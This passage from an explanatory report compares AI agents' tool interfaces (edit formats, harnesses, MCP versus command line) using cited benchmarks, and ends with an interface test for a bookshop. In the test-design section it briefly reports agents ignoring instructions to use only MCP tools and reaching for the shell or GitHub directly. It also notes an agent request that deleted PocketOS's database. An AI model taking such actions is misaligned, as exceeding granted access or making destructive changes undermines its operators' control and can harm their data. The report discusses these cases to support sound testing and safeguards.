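Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, tested the effect of practice more directly. They gave seven models a sandbox with a shell and a file editor and asked them questions on subjects other than programming. With the sandbox, GPT-5's mathematics score rose from 87.8% to 97.9%, but the much smaller Qwen3-4B's fell from 46.0% to 32.5%. After reinforcement learning in the sandbox, weaker models did substantially better with the sandbox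 than without it.

The training also raised the models' scores when they had no sandbox, so familiarity with the shell explains only part of that improvement. Strong models didn't always benefit from the sandbox. GPT-5's score in biomedicine fell from 55.8% to 49.0% with the sandbox.

### Better tools without new training

SWE-agent, a research system from 2024, is the best-known early evidence that an agent's interface affects its results. Rombaut recounts that SWE-agent's developers designed their own shell commands for exploring and editing a code repository, and that this changed how well the agent performed. The commands were new, so the models couldn't have been trained on them, and the effect must have come from the design.

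*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment of this kind. Three models were each given six sets of tools that could do nearly the same things. Each model attempted 65 real software problems ten times with each set, for a total of 11,700 runs. The choice of tools barely affected the average success rate, but it did affect consistency and cost.

The table gives the estimated chance that a model would solve a problem nine times out of nine.

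| Model | Shell only | Shell plus simple search, view and edit tools | Python only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 25.2% |

The simple tools helped the weakest model most, probably because they prevented malformed commands and broken edits. The same tools made the two stronger models less efficient, because those models could otherwise combine several operations in one shell command. With only Python, the models needed 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) than with the shell.

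Adding new search and edit tools to the shell made all three models more consistent, which suggests that familiarity with the shell wasn't the main factor. However, the models may well have been trained on similar tools, since mainstream coding agents have them.

### One bug, three ways to fix it

*I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, February 2026) compared editing tools that accept changes in different formats. Bölük took files from React, a library for building websites, and added a small bug to each, such as a reversed condition. Sixteen models tried to fix 180 of these bugs three times with each tool.

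The first format was OpenAI's patch format. The second was the find-and-replace format that Claude Code uses, where the model must reproduce the old text exactly, including the spaces. Bölük designed the third, called hashline, which puts a short tag on every line the model reads:

```text
7:c2|total = price
8:f1|return total
```

To change the first of these lines, the model sends a request to replace `7:c2` with new text. If someone has edited that line in the meantime, its tag will normally have changed, so the harness will reject the request.

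Nearly every model did worst with the patch format. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 fixed 6.7% of the bugs with patches but 68.3% with hashline. Most models did at least as well with hashline as with find-and-replace.

This experiment is weaker evidence for the familiarity theory than it first appears. Bölük attributes the failed patches to these models not knowing OpenAI's format, which is plausible. But the models did better with hashline, which was new to all of them, so the patch format may just be harder to write.

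The results also come from small artificial bugs in one codebase, and the person who designed the winning format ran the test. The scoring compared each result with the original file, so a different but correct fix could count as a failure.

### When newer models did worse

Ronacher found the strongest hint that training on one tool can make a model worse with another. In July 2026, Ronacher reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, when calling Pi's edit tool. Older Claude models didn't do this. The edit itself was correct in the calls Ronacher inspected, but Pi rejected those calls because its schema has no such fields.

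The error depended heavily on the conversation. Ronacher couldn't reproduce it with a simple new request and needed another user's saved sessions. When Ronacher continued one of these, about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation halved the failure rate.

Strict mode, an option that enforces the schema while the model writes, eliminated the errors in Ronacher's tests. A model writes a tool call one token at a time, choosing each token from many candidates, and strict mode presumably removes the candidates that would break the schema. After writing the new text in one of Pi's edits, for example, the model could close the edit but couldn't start another field.

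Ronacher hypothesises that Anthropic's newer models make up names for fields that don't exist in Pi's tool because of how they were trained. Claude Code's edit tool has one optional field, `replace_all`, and its harness silently ignores fields it doesn't recognise. If the models were trained in a harness like this, they may have learned to expect an optional field, and nothing would have penalised them for inventing one.

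This explanation fits the pattern of errors well, but Anthropic hasn't published the training details that would confirm it. Earlier reasoning also influences the errors, so something about long conversations plays a part too. Ronacher found no similar problem in the Codex models, though GPT-5.6 wasn't available to test. Willison responded the same day in *Better Models* (2026), but discussed the theory without testing it.

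In Pi, an invented field only leads to a retry. A harness that silently ignores the field can do more harm. For example, the bookshop's agent might call a tool to cancel an order and add `dry_run: true`, expecting a preview. If the tool has no such field and the harness drops it, the tool cancels the order. A harness should reject unknown fields on any tool that changes customer data, even though this causes more failed calls.

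### Dependence on one company's harness

Ronacher worries that if a model is trained mostly in one company's harness, every other harness will have to copy that harness's quirks. Willison asks whether independent harnesses should include several edit tools and use the best one for each model. According to Rombaut, Aider already does something similar by choosing an edit format to suit the model.

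Bölük thinks independent developers are better placed to solve the problem, because no AI company will tune its harness for a competitor's models. But these developers can lose access to the models. Anthropic stopped OpenCode from using Claude through Claude Code subscriptions, and Google disabled Bölük's Gemini account during the benchmark. Bölük says Google gave no reason.

Some differences between harnesses have little to do with who trained the model. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-app tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed 2% in OpenCode and 12% in Cursor, a difference of only five tasks. Anthropic makes neither harness, so the result isn't evidence that Claude works best in Anthropic's own harness.

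The safest course for the bookshop is to keep its most important parts outside any harness. If the order service and its database roles work the same way with Codex and Claude Code, the owner can switch products without rebuilding the protections.

### MCP calls, code or the command line

Developers also disagree about how an agent should reach outside services. Suppose the bookshop's owner wants to know which of last week's 200 orders are late:

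- With direct MCP calls, the model might request each order's status separately. The harness adds all 200 results to the conversation.
- With code execution, the model writes a short program that calls the same MCP tool 200 times and prints only the late orders. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a design in which an isolated sandbox runs this program.
- With the command line, the model runs an ordinary program, such as one that lists the week's orders, and filters its output.

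Code execution improves privacy here because most of the order data never reaches the model's provider. But the harness now has to confine a program as well as check tool calls, and one approval can cover 200 actions.

| | Direct MCP calls | Code that calls MCP tools | Command line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the model already knows | How to fill in a schema | A programming language, but not the tools' names | Common programs; a new one has help text |
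| What takes up the conversation | Tool descriptions and every result | The descriptions it needs and whatever the code prints | A short description of the shell and the output |
| Where checks can apply | Harness and server, for each call | Server, for each call; a sandbox, for the code | Sandbox, login rights and the service itself |
| What the log contains | Each tool and its arguments | The code, plus the server's record of each call | The command, but not every program it starts |

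Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, argue that the command line suits a programmer's own local work and MCP suits work that involves other people's systems. They estimate that an MCP server with 80 tools adds about 55,000 tokens to the conversation before the agent does anything. If the model can look up tool descriptions as it needs them, the server adds about 170 tokens at the start.

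The security comparison is less convincing because it assumes an unrestricted shell on one side and a properly configured MCP server on the other. In one example, the command-line agent logs in to a customer database as an administrator, while the MCP server allows only reading. Most of that difference comes from the logins, not the interfaces.

Their advice to combine the two still makes sense. The bookshop's agent could use a sandboxed shell to work on the website and a few narrow MCP tools to answer customers.

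### What the benchmarks found

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, report what looks like a clear win for the command line. They gave agents 729 office tasks on three business systems. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Interface | Tasks completed | Average cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing MCP servers | 32.9% | $0.51 |
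| Web browser | 72.2% | $3.29 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 |

The MCP servers did badly mainly because their tools couldn't do everything the tasks required. When an agent had to order an iPad, it found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it created a support ticket instead. A single general tool that could send any request to the business system closed nearly the whole gap, so the problem was the choice of tools rather than the protocol.

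Like `execute_sql`, though, such a tool can do anything that the account behind it allows.

The same team also found a cheap substitute for training, which was to let the terminal agent save notes about what worked. On ServiceNow, a system for managing office services, the average cost per task fell from $0.78 to $0.44, and the success rate rose by 3.4 percentage points. On GitLab, a site for sharing code, the agent wrote only two files of notes and saved no money, probably because the model already knew GitLab well. The tasks ran in a fixed order, so the exact savings could differ elsewhere. The notes need the same protection as an agent's other stored instructions.

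In August 2026, Alier Forment and colleagues compared MCP with the command line on one GitHub task, which was to find an issue, fix a file and propose the change. They used seven harnesses and five models, and checked the results in the repository rather than relying on the agents' reports. In the five harnesses that support MCP, 16 of 19 runs succeeded with each interface.

Token use varied too much to favour either MCP or the command line. In 13 pairs with the same harness and model, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Repeating an identical set-up typically changed the total by a factor of about 1.5, so most of these differences could be chance. The harness mattered far more, with a 20-fold gap between the ones that used the fewest and the most tokens. Pi used the fewest, but the team didn't test it with a Claude model, so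 its good result doesn't conflict with Ronacher's.

The smallest model in the study, with 27 billion parameters, completed the task with MCP in all five harnesses. Its two incomplete runs in the main experiment both used the command line. This suggests that familiarity with the shell was not decisive, since small models should otherwise have had more trouble with MCP.

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, compared MCP-style tools with text commands while removing most other differences between them. Both offered the same set of actions, carried out by the same software. Across six models and three simulated environments, models scored higher with the MCP-style tools in 8 of 18 comparisons and with the text commands in the other 10.

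Some gaps were very large. In a household simulation, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1% with the MCP style and 56.7% with commands. In a shopping simulation, it did better with the MCP style, scoring 64.4% against 59.5%. Scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the stronger models, never differed by more than 4 points between the two styles. The commands were specific to the experiment, not standard programs like `grep`, so it tests the effect of a request's form rather than of exposure to real tools during training.

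Shi and colleagues also tried a system that records which action the model has chosen and, if the call is malformed, lets the model correct only the call's form. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in all six combinations of environment and interface, by up to 9.0 points.

These studies don't show that one interface is better in general. The results depend on the model, the harness, and whether the tools can do what the task requires. The practical way to choose is to test the options on the developer's own tasks.

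### A test for the bookshop

Suppose the owner is choosing between MCP tools and a small command-line program for questions about orders. A fair test would change only that interface:

1. The owner writes 40 realistic tasks. Some should have no permitted solution, so that the right response is to stop and ask.
2. Both versions offer the same operations and connect through the same database role. The model, harness, instructions, sandbox and time limit also stay the same.
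3. Each run starts with a fresh copy of a database of invented customers.
4. The agent has credentials for only the interface under test.
5. A program checks the database, files and network log after each run. It doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it did.
6. The owner runs each task five times with each version, in random order.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. In an earlier experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, only 6 of 21 agents with MCP tools used them exclusively. Others used the shell or contacted GitHub directly, and telling agents which interface to use made little difference. Removing the shell's credentials worked much better, though a few agents still tried the shell.

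The owner should also distinguish the agent's failures from mistakes in the setup. One of the team's MCP runs failed because a configuration file contained the name of a credential instead of its value. The run looked like an ordinary failure until the team read the agent's last message. After they fixed the file, the share of MCP spending that went to failed runs fell from more than 40% to 12.9%.

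The results should include at least three separate measures:

| Measure | What to count | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | Runs that end with the right answer or the right change | Extra changes that nobody asked for |
| Invalid calls | Requests with a wrong name, field or type, including those the agent later corrects | Valid requests about the wrong order |
| Out-of-scope actions | Changes, reads and messages that the task didn't authorise, including attempts that a control blocked | Harm that the checks don't look for |

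With 200 runs of each version, chance could easily explain a small difference. If one version succeeds 80% of the time and the other 85%, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, even if every run is independent. If the owner sees no out-of-scope actions in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

The owner shouldn't combine these measures into one score, because an improvement in one can hide a problem in another. Strict mode might reduce invalid calls to zero while the agent still cancels the wrong customer's order with a valid call. Bechard and colleagues checked success by looking for the requested change, so they had to audit the agents' other changes separately. They found few unintended changes with either the terminal or the browser, but a single one can do serious harm, as when a valid request deleted PocketOS's database on the first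 attempt.
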